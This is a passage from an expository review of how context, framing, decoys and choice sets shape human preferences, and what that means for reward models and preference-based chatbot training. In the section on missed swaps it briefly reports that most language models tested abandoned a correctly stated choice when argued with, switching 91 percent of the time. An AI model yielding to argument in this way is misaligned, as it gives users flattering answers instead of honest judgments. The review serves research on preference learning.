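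A shift this large and this regular rules out random noise and a complete lack of opinion, because people with no opinion would not all move the same way. The natural interpretation is that people construct their preferences in response to the wording. They dislike guaranteed deaths and like guaranteed rescues, and the wording determines which they think about. But the two groups may also have understood different things. A reader who takes "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200" is considering a better option than one who reads that 400 will die. Before calling a result a framing effect, an analyst should ask some respondents what they took each version to mean.

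The same problem affects a test that Ghafouri and colleagues ran on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. They picked three pairs of requests that they judged to differ only in wording. In 16.7 percent of 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

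The averages for each pair are more informative than these extremes. The first reactor request averaged 79.6 and the second 64.7, so the change in wording, or a difference in meaning that the researchers overlooked, shifted ratings in a common direction. Two requests about reverse-engineering an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, even though 22 percent of people rated them more than 30 points apart, about as many as for the reactor pair. The differences for the app pair mostly cancelled out, as random errors would. PluriHarms contains no repeated requests, so we can't tell how many of these large gaps would have appeared with identical wording.

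Annotators can also give consistent answers while interpreting the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues imagine three annotators who judge which reply is more "helpful". One takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and the third actionable. Each could give the same answers every week, in any order, so their disagreement would look like a difference in taste. To detect this, researchers have to interview annotators or check statistically whether particular items work differently in different groups. The remedy is to ask a clearer question rather than to train a separate reward model for each annotator, which would preserve the misunderstanding.

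### Asking for a different kind of answer

If people have a fixed ranking, it should show up whether they choose between two options or put a price on each. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that it often doesn't. They later repeated the experiment with gamblers at a Las Vegas casino, using pairs of bets such as this one:

- Bet A: an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
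- Bet B: a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers first chose the bet they would rather play. Later they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would accept for it. They chose A and B about equally often, but priced B higher 88 percent of the time. Of those who had chosen A, 87 percent asked more for B.

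Random error would produce reversals in both directions. But if 87 percent of those who chose A priced B higher, and 88 percent of all participants did, then only about 11 percent of those who chose B can have priced A higher. Knowing which bet a person had chosen therefore barely helped predict which one that person would price higher. Reluctance to part with a possession, as in the mug experiment, could have raised the selling prices, but it would have had to raise B's price much more than A's to reverse the order.

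This result is harder than a framing effect to dismiss as a misunderstanding, because people saw identical descriptions of the bets both times. As with the mug prices, though, it doesn't show whether people already have a ranking that one of the questions distorts, or form one only when a question draws their attention to the odds or the prize. Either way, an analyst who collects only choices will infer different utilities than an analyst who collects only prices. Developers should not assume that comparisons between chatbot replies measure the same thing as ratings of single replies.

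### Adding an option

The last test changes the choice set. *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2018) names three well-known ways this can alter people's preferences: the similarity, compromise and attraction effects.

In the similarity effect, a new option takes choices mainly from the one it resembles. Suppose shoppers split evenly between a $200 camera rated 60 for quality and a $300 camera rated 75. A shop then adds a $305 camera rated 76. If the shares become 50, 25 and 25 percent, the odds of choosing the $200 camera over the $300 one rise from 1:1 to 2:1. This violates IIA, but as with "cat" and "feline", tastes that vary between shoppers but stay fixed for each shopper would explain it.

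In the compromise effect, an option gains share because adding another option makes it the middle one. Suppose the shop instead adds a $400 camera rated 90, and the shares become 30 percent for the $200 camera, 45 for the $300 one and 25 for the new one. The $300 camera was as popular as the $200 one before, and is now 1.5 times as popular. Fixed tastes could explain this too, but only if the new camera took 20 of the 50 shoppers who preferred the cheapest camera to the middle one, and just 5 of the 50 who preferred the middle one. It would be strange for those 20 to like both the cheapest and the most expensive camera better than the one in between.

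In the attraction effect, also called the decoy effect, adding an option that is plainly worse than one of the original options makes people more likely to choose that original option. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) offered one group a choice between a 73 percent chance of winning $12 and a 28 percent chance of winning $33, and 21 percent chose the $33 gamble. Another group could also choose a 28 percent chance of winning $30, which nobody should want when the same chance of $33 is available. Only one person in 199 chose this decoy, but the share choosing the $33 gamble rose to 37 percent. A mix of people with different but fixed preferences can't explain this increase.

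*Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) found all three effects when people judged the sizes of shapes. If these effects occur in perception, they are unlikely to depend only on how shoppers justify a purchase. But Frederick and colleagues tried and failed to replicate that study's attraction effect.

### Decoys among realistic options

Frederick and colleagues suspected that the attraction effect depends on describing options with numbers. They ran 19 studies with decoys among things people could see, taste or recognise, including hotel rooms, jelly beans, fruit and films. None produced a significant attraction effect. When a diluted grape drink was added, the normal grape drink's share fell from 53 to 39 percent, though this could have been chance. Adding "Duck Fart Spring Water" reduced the share of the brand it was meant to help from 70 to 52 percent, a significant result in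 the opposite direction to an attraction effect. The researchers call this a repulsion effect, in which a bad option puts people off similar options.

The researchers then kept the options the same and changed only how they presented them. For the gambles, people saw the odds either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. For televisions, they saw picture quality as a score or as a sample image. The table shows the percentage of people who chose the option that the decoy was supposed to help.

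| | Numbers, no decoy | Numbers, decoy | Picture, no decoy | Picture, decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble for $516 | 14 | 28 | 24 | 26 |
| Gamble for $33 | 21 | 37 | 34 | 35 |
| $350 television | 33 | 57 | 53 | 35 |

The decoy worked with numbers but not with pictures, possibly because numbers let people calculate exchange rates. In an example from Frederick and colleagues, one car costs $10,000 more than another and travels 10 miles further per gallon. At $1,000 per extra mile per gallon, it looks like good value beside a third car, for which one extra mile per gallon costs $7,000. People can't make that calculation from photographs. The table also shows a context effect without a decoy. When there were only two gambles, more people took the risky one if they saw a wheel.

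The drop for the television with pictures was not quite significant, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the test online with about 4,000 people. When the options were described with numbers, this larger study supports the attraction effect only after an adjustment. The television's raw share went from 29 percent without the decoy to 28 percent with it, and 16 percent of people chose the decoy. The researchers assumed that those people had clicked at random and that equally many had clicked each of the other options at random. After they subtracted all the random clicks, the television's share was 10 percent without the decoy and 23 percent with it.

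Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reported 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 types of product. Only 11 succeeded reliably, fewer than expected given the size of the studies. Verbal descriptions and pictures again weakened the effect.

Defenders of the effect replied that these tests did not meet its conditions. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) quote the marketing researchers Huber, Payne and Puto, who had introduced the effect in 1982, as saying that a decoy will do little when a person clearly prefers one of the original options. This is a fair objection to some of the 19 studies. Even when a group splits evenly between cherry and grape drinks, each person may strongly prefer one of them, and a diluted drink would then not change anyone's choice. But the reply also limits the effect to choices that people find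 difficult or don't care much about.

Another reply is that people have to notice that the decoy is worse. Rath and colleagues (2025) found that the effect appeared with rectangles whenever the decoy was clearly inferior to one option but not the other, and they attribute earlier failures to stimuli that lacked this property. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022) argue in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* that numbers can't be essential to the effect, because animals show it and people show a smaller version of it with geometric shapes. However, *Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice* reports that decoys had no reliable effect in a preregistered experiment in which 50 people each made 400 judgments, using a task adapted from research on monkeys. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* suggests that the repulsion effect may depend on how the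 options are arranged on the screen, which makes it hard to generalise from one experiment to another.

*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers and 29,538 observations, helps explain why both sides can cite so much evidence. It distinguishes an option's share relative to a rival from its absolute share of all choices. All three effects reliably changed relative shares, but the attraction and compromise effects only weakly affected absolute shares. A change in relative shares is enough to refute IIA, but only a rise in an absolute share rules out fixed tastes that differ between people, and the evidence for such a rise is much weaker.

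The attraction effect therefore occurs when options are presented as tables of numbers, but analysts shouldn't assume it occurs everywhere. Chatbot replies are closer to the films and drinks than to the tables, since readers judge their tone and content directly. None of these experiments used chatbot replies, so a developer who shows annotators three or more replies at a time would have to test for the effect.

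### What a missed swap shows

Unlike the tests above, in which people choose again after something changes, Wu's experiment had participants choose once and secretly swapped the responses afterwards. The participants openly objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps.

The justifications suggest that people noticed more than this. In 34.5 percent of cases, they described the response they had actually chosen, although the other one was on the screen. In 21 percent, they praised features of the response that had been swapped in, and in 35.5 percent they wrote something too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

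A participant who praised the response they had rejected might still choose their original one if shown both again. Missing a swap is therefore weaker evidence of an unstable preference than choosing differently when the wording or the choice set changes. Wu did not show participants the pairs a second time, but lists this as future work. Earlier research that Wu cites came closer to such a retest. After researchers secretly swapped photographs of faces, people's later choices shifted towards the face they had been told they chose.

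Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the problem. Wu told 15 models released in 2024 and 2025 that they had preferred the response they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when Wu correctly described a model's choice and then argued for the other response, the typical model switched 91 percent of the time.

### Random errors and shared ones

Wu also tested how much unstable labels would matter by reversing a random fraction of the labels in a public dataset of human comparisons and training reward models on the result. In the smaller of the two models, accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 percent of the labels were reversed, and by 4.5 points when 30 percent were. It fell to chance only when half were reversed. The average gap between the scores of better and worse responses shrank much faster, halving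 at about 16 percent reversed labels in the smaller model and 33 percent in the larger one.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this. If an option wins with probability p and a fraction e of the labels are flipped at random, it appears to win with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. For p = 0.7 and e = 0.3, that is 0.58. The score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.32, but the better option still comes out ahead, as it will for any e below one half, so a good deal of random error leaves the ranking intact. Accuracy depends only on which option scores higher, so it hardly changes. Wu rightly warns that developers who monitor only accuracy won't notice the damage.

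Context effects are more dangerous when they push many people in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains this with a model in which each annotator's preferences depend on their state, such as stress. The reward model learns the average over states. Suppose annotators choose A 70 percent of the time when rested and 40 percent when exhausted, and produce 70 percent of their labels while exhausted. A then wins 49 percent of the comparisons and gets the lower score. Collecting more labels under the same conditions will only make the developer more confident of the wrong order. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but reports no data, so whether this happens in practice is unknown.

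Wu's random flips don't imitate errors of this kind. A further experiment comes closer by flipping the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps. This removed nearly all of what the reward models had learned, while flipping the 30 percent with the largest gaps did much less harm. If context mostly affects close calls, it affects the labels that matter most to training a reward model. However, Wu's evidence that close calls are the most vulnerable comes from the language models, not the human participants.

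Ghafouri and colleagues report a shared bias in the human ratings in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. In the paper's main result, filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests.

The researchers measured inconsistency by grouping the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in random groups of that person's ratings. They did not ask anyone the same question twice. By this measure, someone who gives every request about self-harm a score of 90 is consistent, while someone who gives 20 to a request for safety advice and 95 to a request for instructions is less consistent, although the second person may simply be reading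 more carefully. Filtering out inconsistent people may therefore remove those who judge each request on its merits and keep those who react to the topic.

The figure of 18.6 percent is also difficult to trace. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per request and compared their majority verdict with that of the full pool. Verdicts changed for 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't give the total number of requests behind these counts. It also doesn't report how many verdicts would change if the researchers removed half of the annotators at random, which is needed to show that inconsistency matters. The result is good evidence that verdicts from five people depend on who those people are, but weak evidence that the excluded people had no real preferences.

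These experiments don't show that people's judgments are unstable on every question. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, and note that the inconsistencies they found persist among people who answer unambiguous items consistently. For two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, 89 percent of annotators gave ratings within 15 points of each other, compared with 58 percent for the two reactor requests. A context-free score could be accurate enough to teach a chatbot not to repeat the user's question back as an answer, but unreliable for teaching it how to discuss a controversial public figure.

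## Models of how people actually choose

An analyst who finds context effects needs a model that includes them. Psychologists have proposed several, and each requires the analyst to estimate more than the context-free model does. Some describe the steps a person takes to reach a decision. Others only drop an assumption, such as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and the analyst uses the data to determine what replaces it.

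### Prospect theory

Prospect theory alters both the utilities and the probabilities that expected utility theory combines. Most researchers use the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. In this version, people count each outcome x as a gain or a loss from their reference point and value it as follows:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

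The exponent makes each further dollar matter slightly less, so a gain of $200 is worth 1.84 times as much as a gain of $100. The factor of 2.25 is loss aversion. People also replace each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

A 1 percent chance of a gain gets a weight of about 5.5 percent, and a 99 percent chance gets only 91 percent. The model therefore gives unlikely gains more weight than their probability and near-certain gains less. These weights are based on median parameters from 25 graduate students, so they don't necessarily describe any one student.

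Bet A from the Las Vegas experiment offers an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The gain has a value of 8.906 and a weight of 0.7352, and the loss has a value of −36.88 and a weight of 0.1524. The bet's value is 0.7352 × 8.906 − 0.1524 × 36.88, or 0.93, the same as about 0.9 chips for certain. Bet B, which offers a small chance of winning 79 chips, has a value of 4.67, the same as about 5.8 chips for certain.

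With these parameters, the theory predicts that people will prefer B. The gamblers did price B higher, but they chose the two bets about equally often. For a given reference point, prospect theory assigns each bet one value, so it can explain this difference between prices and choices only if the reference point moves when people imagine owning a ticket.

The theory better predicts choices about the disease expected to kill 600 people. If people count lives saved as gains, saving 200 for certain is worth 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 94, so the theory predicts that they will choose the certain option. If they count deaths as losses, 400 certain deaths are worth −438 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth −353, so it predicts that they will choose the gamble. Most respondents chose as predicted, although the parameters came from choices about money.

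When a gamble has several possible gains, the 1992 version applies the weighting function to the chance of winning at least each amount. If a gamble pays $92 with probability 0.1 and $25 otherwise, the $92 gets a weight of 0.19 and the $25 gets the remaining 0.81. This prevents the model from ranking a plainly worse gamble above a better one, which the original 1979 version could do.

Analysts usually predict how often people choose each gamble by putting the two prospect-theory values into the logit formula, which gives a Bradley–Terry model. Framing can change these values by moving the reference point, but adding a third gamble can't, so the model still satisfies IIA. Prospect theory departs much further from expected utility than from a context-free utility.

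Prospect theory is also easy to fit. An analyst needs only two exponents, a loss-aversion factor, two weighting parameters and a noise level, and can estimate them from a modest number of choices. However, the theory doesn't specify the reference point, so the analyst has to know or guess it. It also applies only to options with stated outcomes and probabilities, so an analyst can't use it to score a chatbot's reply.

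### Elimination by aspects

Tversky had proposed a different model in 1972, elimination by aspects, for options that people describe by their features. A person picks a feature at random, with important features more likely to come up, and discards every option that lacks it. The person then repeats this until one option is left. Features that all the remaining options share play no part, because they eliminate nothing. In symbols:

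P(x from S) = Σ [u(a) / Σ u(b)] × P(x from S_a).

Here u(a) is the importance of feature a, and S_a is the set of options in S that have it. The outer sum runs over the features of x that some other option in S lacks, and the inner sum over all features that distinguish between options in S.

This solves the problem of the mug with a dollar inside. If the mug has an importance of 12, the pen 12 and the dollar 1, the mug with the dollar beats the pen with probability 13/25, or 52 percent. It always beats the same mug without the dollar, because the dollar is the only feature that distinguishes them.

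The model also gives sensible shares for "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose being about dogs and being about cats are equally important, and the exact word hardly matters. Half the time the person chooses "dog", and half the time they are left with "cat" and "feline" and pick either one, so the shares are a half, a quarter and a quarter. A mixed population of dog lovers and cat lovers would produce the same shares, but here they come from one undecided person.

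Elimination by aspects can't produce the attraction effect, because in this model adding an option never raises the share of an existing one. Its general form can also have up to 2^n − 3 free parameters for n options. For ten options, that is 1,021 parameters, with only 45 pairs to estimate them from. Analysts can avoid having so many parameters by listing the features in advance, which is practical for phone contracts but much harder for pieces of text.

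### Decision field theory

In decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend introduced in 1993, preferences build up while a person thinks. Attention shifts from moment to moment, for example between the price of a camera and its quality. At each moment, an option's valence is its advantage over the average option on whatever the person is attending to. The preference state P_i of option i then changes as follows:

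P_i(t + 1) = s × P_i(t) + v_i(t + 1) − Σ c_ij × P_j(t), where the sum is over the other options j.

The valence is v_i, and s controls how well the person remembers earlier comparisons. c_ij controls how strongly option j suppresses option i, and is larger for options that resemble each other. The person chooses the first option whose preference state reaches a threshold.

The suppression term produces the attraction effect, in which a bad option helps a similar, better one. A decoy keeps losing comparisons, so its preference state falls below zero, say to −2. If c is 0.05 for the similar, better camera, the decoy adds 0.10 to that camera's state at each step. If c is 0.001 for a quite different camera, the decoy adds only 0.002. Shifting attention produces the similarity effect. Two similar high-quality cameras compete with each other when the person thinks about quality, while the cheap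 camera has no close rival when the person thinks about price.

Because suppression takes time to build up, the theory predicts that the attraction and compromise effects will grow as people deliberate longer. Experimenters have found that they do, and that time pressure weakens them. Elimination by aspects and prospect theory make no predictions about time.

Of these models, this one describes the decision process in the most detail and requires the most information for each choice. The analyst has to measure the options' attributes and estimate how much attention each attribute gets, the memory and suppression coefficients, the noise and the threshold. Different combinations of these estimates can produce similar choices, so researchers often use response times as well.

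### Neural networks that score the whole choice set

A neural network can let an option's score depend on the alternatives without any theory of why. Pfannschmidt and colleagues propose two designs. In the first, the score of option x in the company of other options C is

U(x, C) = U0(x) + the average of U1(x, y) over every y in C.

U0 is an ordinary context-free score. U1(x, y) measures how much the presence of y helps x, and the network learns both. In one example, U0 is zero for every option, b contributes 0.7 to a, and a contributes 0.2 to b. If the third option is c, which contributes 0.5 to a and 0.8 to b, averaging the contributions gives a score of 0.60 for a and 0.50 for b. If the third option is d, which contributes 0.1 to a and 0.9 to b, the scores are 0.40 for a and 0.55 for b. Replacing c with d reverses the order of a and b.

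The second design averages the numerical descriptions of all the options and scores each option against that average. This is faster for large sets because the network doesn't have to evaluate every pair. Both designs ignore the order of the options, so neither can represent a preference for the option on the left.

Estimating these scores requires choices or rankings from many different sets, which most preference datasets lack. Pfannschmidt and colleagues noted that context-dependence was hard to establish in the standard ranking datasets, so they built new test problems. One was to rank points by how central they are in a given set, so the right ranking depends on the set by definition. Their networks beat context-free ones, which shows that the networks can learn context-dependence where it exists, but not that people's choices depend on context in this way.

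### Testing the models on ten thousand gambles

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) compared models of each kind on the same data. It analyzed 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles, whereas the previous largest dataset of risky choices had fewer than 300. The problems came from a larger collection called choices13k. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) reports that 14,711 online workers each faced 20 problems five times for this collection.

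The researchers arranged the models as a ladder, with each rung removing a restriction. At every rung a neural network learned the best function of the permitted form, so that a model wouldn't lose merely because a theorist had picked the wrong curve. Writing x for payoffs and p for probabilities, the main rungs were:

- Expected utility, where the value of gamble A is Σ u(x)p.
- Prospect theory, where it is Σ u(x)π(p), with π a learned weighting function.
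- Any value-based model, where the value of A can be any function of A's own payoffs and probabilities.
- A context-dependent model, where the probability of choosing A can be any function of both gambles.

The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose. The mixture of theories is a simplified context-dependent model that the researchers built afterwards.

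| Model | Majority choice predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41 |
| Prospect theory | 82.33 |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15 |
| Context-dependent | 84.81 |

Prospect theory makes about 9 more correct predictions per thousand problems than expected utility, and a fully context-dependent model makes another 25. The researchers' main measure was the squared error in the predicted share of people choosing each gamble. On that measure, the value-based model improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory had improved on expected utility, and the step to context-dependence brought the largest improvement.

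Accuracy on majority choices understates the improvement, because a model can correctly predict which option most people choose and still be far off on the share who choose it. Later work quotes mean squared errors of 0.0204 for prospect theory and 0.0113 for the mixture of theories. The typical error in the predicted share therefore fell from about 14 percentage points to 11.

Peterson and colleagues then tested which kind of context mattered. Predictions hardly improved when the utility of a payoff could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but they improved a great deal when it could depend on the payoffs in the rival gamble. Adding the rival gamble's probabilities helped little more.

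The mixture of theories makes this easier to interpret. It blends two utility functions, one of them loss-averse, and two weighting functions, one of which leaves probabilities unchanged while the other exaggerates small ones. A network takes both gambles as input and determines how much each function contributes. The largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the spread of payoffs best predicted which utility function contributed more. Loss aversion therefore seems to describe some choices well and others badly, which a single set of prospect-theory parameters can't express.

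This doesn't prove that a gamble's value depends on the gamble it is compared with. The simpler models all assume that the choice probability depends only on the gap between two values. If values stay fixed but people make fewer mistakes when two gambles are easy to compare, a model that uses information about both will still predict better. The mug with the dollar is an example of an easy comparison. The context-dependent model outperformed expected utility most on problems where one gamble was better in every outcome and on problems that set a likely loss against high uncertainty. Ease of comparison could explain the improvement on the first type, but it is a less obvious explanation for the second.

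The flexible learned models also needed the large dataset, because with only as much data as earlier experiments had provided, they tended to predict less accurately than models designed by people. On the full dataset, none of 21 other well-known theories predicted choices better than prospect theory, even though several of them account for context.

### How well the results hold up

*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on choices13k predicted laboratory choices poorly, which suggests that the dataset did not reveal general facts about human choice. A network trained on choices13k had a mean squared error of 0.013 on new problems from that dataset and 0.019 on laboratory problems. A network adapted to laboratory data had an error of 0.005 on laboratory problems, but 0.028 on choices13k.

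Online workers' choices were closer to an even split than those of people in the laboratory, even when one gamble was plainly better. For 95 percent of such problems in the laboratory, between 84 and 100 percent of people chose the better gamble. Online, the range was 62 to 97 percent. Thomas and colleagues closed more than half of the gap between the networks by adding noise to the laboratory network's predictions. They assumed that 28 percent of online workers guessed, and they multiplied the log-odds for everyone else by 0.62. If the laboratory network predicts that 95 percent will choose the better gamble, the adjusted prediction is 76 percent.

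This leaves the case for context-dependence mostly intact, because the laboratory network also took both gambles into account. But it casts doubt on the details of what the online models learned. For instance, the mixture of theories uses a fixed probability for problems where one gamble is plainly better, and part of that probability may reflect how many workers were guessing. Developers who fit flexible models to online annotators' answers also risk treating carelessness as preference.

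Giving a learning algorithm a good theory to start from can also improve predictions. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which teams trained on 210 choice problems and then predicted choices in 60 new ones. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th out of 20. The winner fed an algorithm the predictions of a model called BEAST, along with features based on BEAST's assumptions. BEAST combines a gamble's expected value with several kinds of mental simulation of how the gambles might turn out, and some of these simulations compare the two gambles directly.

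On choices without feedback, BEAST alone had an error of 0.0100, against 0.0198 for a version of prospect theory with random choice. It would take the average of about 15 people's choices to predict the next person better than BEAST did, but only about 7 to beat prospect theory. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version, reports that the hybrid also outperforms neural networks trained on extensive data and generalises to new experimental settings.

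Comparing the gambles with each other also helped in a recent search for simple formulas. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used an algorithm that builds equations from basic operations and favors accurate, short ones. On choices13k, the algorithm recovered expected utility and also prospect theory, with 82.4 percent accuracy for prospect theory. The best formula it found had curved utilities and probability weights like prospect theory's, but based the choice on each gamble's advantages over the other.

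### Language models trained to predict people

Researchers have also trained language models to predict human choices from a written description of an experiment. The best-known is Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model. Its developers trained it on Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models did.

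Such accuracy doesn't require a large model. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models on the same data. Before training, one with 0.6 billion parameters typically assigned a probability of 48 percent to the choices people made. Training raised this to 59 percent, and with suitable settings a model of this size matched Centaur. Size mattered much more for kinds of experiment that were missing from the training data. On those, only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one, which suggests that most had learned the experiments in the training data more than how people behave in general.

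The models did use the content of the experiments. When Oh and Gobet replaced the specific stimuli and feedback with generic placeholders, the models lost 76 percent of what training had taught them. Oh and Gobet still describe the models as estimates of how predictable people's choices are, not as theories. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition. The models pose a further difficulty for an analyst who has to act on someone's behalf, because they output the probability of a choice and can do so without separately estimating what the person wants.

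In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) sought explanations as well as predictions. They rewarded a language model with 7 billion parameters for writing out its reasoning and then correctly predicting the share of people who would choose each gamble in choices13k. Its error was 0.0148, about the same as for models trained without written reasoning. This is lower than the 0.0204 for prospect theory and higher than the 0.0113 for the mixture of theories, but those two figures come from the earlier study, which used a different selection of problems.

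The written reasoning consisted mostly of expected-value calculations and mentions of risk aversion, and loss aversion appeared less often. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with artificial choices that always maximised expected value, the reasoning shifted towards calculating and comparing expected values, so it reflects the data to some extent. But they acknowledge that a model trained in this way probably selects among theories found in text it was previously trained on, and would not have invented prospect theory.

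### What AI training has taken from prospect theory

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the clearest attempt to bring prospect theory into chatbot training. As well as the "good" or "bad" label on each reply, the method uses a measure of how much more likely training has made that reply: r is the logarithm of the chatbot's current probability of giving the reply divided by its original probability. The reference point z is roughly the average of r over the chatbot's current replies. With σ for the logistic function, the value of a reply is

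λ_G × σ(β(r − z)) if the label is good, and λ_B × σ(β(z − r)) if it is bad.

Training adjusts the chatbot to increase the total value, so good replies become more likely and bad ones less likely. The number β sets how quickly the curve flattens. If β is 1 and r is 1 above the reference point, a good reply has a value of 0.73 λ_G and a bad one 0.27 λ_B. Far from the reference point the curve is nearly flat, so a label that strongly conflicts with what the chatbot has learned has little effect. This can protect training from mistaken labels, but it can also keep the chatbot from learning from correct labels on difficult cases.

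Raheja and Pochhi list prospect theory as KTO's preference model, which overstates the connection. Like prospect theory, KTO has a reference point and a curve that flattens in both directions. But it lacks probability weighting, and it has loss aversion only if the developer gives bad replies a larger weight (λ) than good ones. Developers can also set these weights to compensate for having more labels of one kind, which is unrelated to psychology. The most important difference is that KTO's reference point is calculated from the chatbot's probabilities. An annotator who calls a reply bad is presumably comparing it with what they expected or have recently read, and KTO doesn't model that.

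Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or exceeded the performance of direct preference optimisation (DPO) in chatbots with 1 to 30 billion parameters. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry model to a chatbot's own probabilities instead of training a separate reward model. The result is a good reason to use KTO when only single labels are available, but it is not evidence that annotators are loss-averse, because it could arise from the curve limiting the influence of bad labels.

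### Training without a single score

Other developers have dropped the assumption that every reply has a score. In a general preference model, a network takes two replies and directly outputs the probability that people prefer the first. These probabilities need not fit a single ranking, so the model can represent a cycle, such as one in which people prefer A to B 80 percent of the time, B to C 70 percent and C to A 60 percent.

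If each pair appears equally often in the data, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A the highest score, because A has the best average win rate. A chatbot trained to maximise this score will always answer A, although 60 percent of people would rather have C. Always answering C or B would have the same problem, because B beats C and A beats B.

Nash learning from human feedback sets up a game in which two players each choose a reply, or a set of probabilities over replies. A player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its reply to the opponent's. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) writes the first player's payoff as π₁ᵀPπ₂, where π₁ and π₂ are the players' probabilities and P is the table of preference probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

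For this cycle, the chatbot's equilibrium strategy is to answer A one third of the time, B one sixth and C one half. Against an opponent who always answers A, this mixture wins 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 1/2 of the time. It also wins half the time against B and C, so no reply beats it on average. If all three preferences in the cycle were equally strong, the chatbot would give each answer a third of the time.

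Unlike the Bradley–Terry fit, this solution also handles duplicates. If the dataset gains an exact copy of C, the two versions can share C's probability of one half while A and B keep theirs. Under Bradley–Terry, the copy would raise B's score to the level of A's, because B does well against C and A does badly.

In practice, developers add a penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, as they do in standard RLHF. At the resulting equilibrium, the chatbot's probability of giving a reply is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(w/β), where w is the reply's average win rate against the chatbot's own replies and β is the strength of the penalty. The win rate replaces the reward used in RLHF, but it changes as the chatbot changes. Training also takes more computation, because comparing every pair among ten replies takes 45 comparisons, whereas a reward model computes only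 ten scores.

Nash methods drop an axiom but don't model how people choose. A population's preferences can be cyclic even when no individual's are. In the three-group example by Procaccia and colleagues, every person follows a Bradley–Terry model, yet the population prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Nash methods also assume that the probability of preferring A to B is the same whatever the wording, the order or the other options. They would reproduce a framing effect in the annotators' answers, just as a reward model would.

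Reported advantages over Bradley–Terry are clearest for data that contain cycles. In *Beyond Bradley–Terry Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues represent each reply as a list of numbers instead of one score, which allows cycles without running the network on every pair. On preferences constructed to be cyclic, Bradley–Terry did no better than guessing. Their model also outperformed Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better reply. This doesn't show that ordinary annotators have many cyclic preferences, because a more flexible model can also predict better for other reasons. When preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the Nash equilibrium without a penalty is to give the highest-scoring reply, so the extra comparisons have no benefit.

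Averaging can hide disagreement in Nash methods too. Horwitz and colleagues point out that a reply some people love and others hate can have the same average win rate as one everybody finds acceptable. Their method gives extra weight to the comparisons a reply is likely to lose. They found no significant drop in how often people preferred the resulting replies, and safety improved consistently. Because the baseline was an ordinary Nash method, the experiment shows the benefit of attending to bad outcomes but doesn't show whether abandoning the single score helps.

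## Whether context-dependent choices are mistakes

An analyst who acts for other people has to decide whether context effects are mistakes, even if a model predicts them accurately. An analyst who judges wrongly will either override a genuine preference or leave a mistake uncorrected and give people something they would reject if they thought about it.

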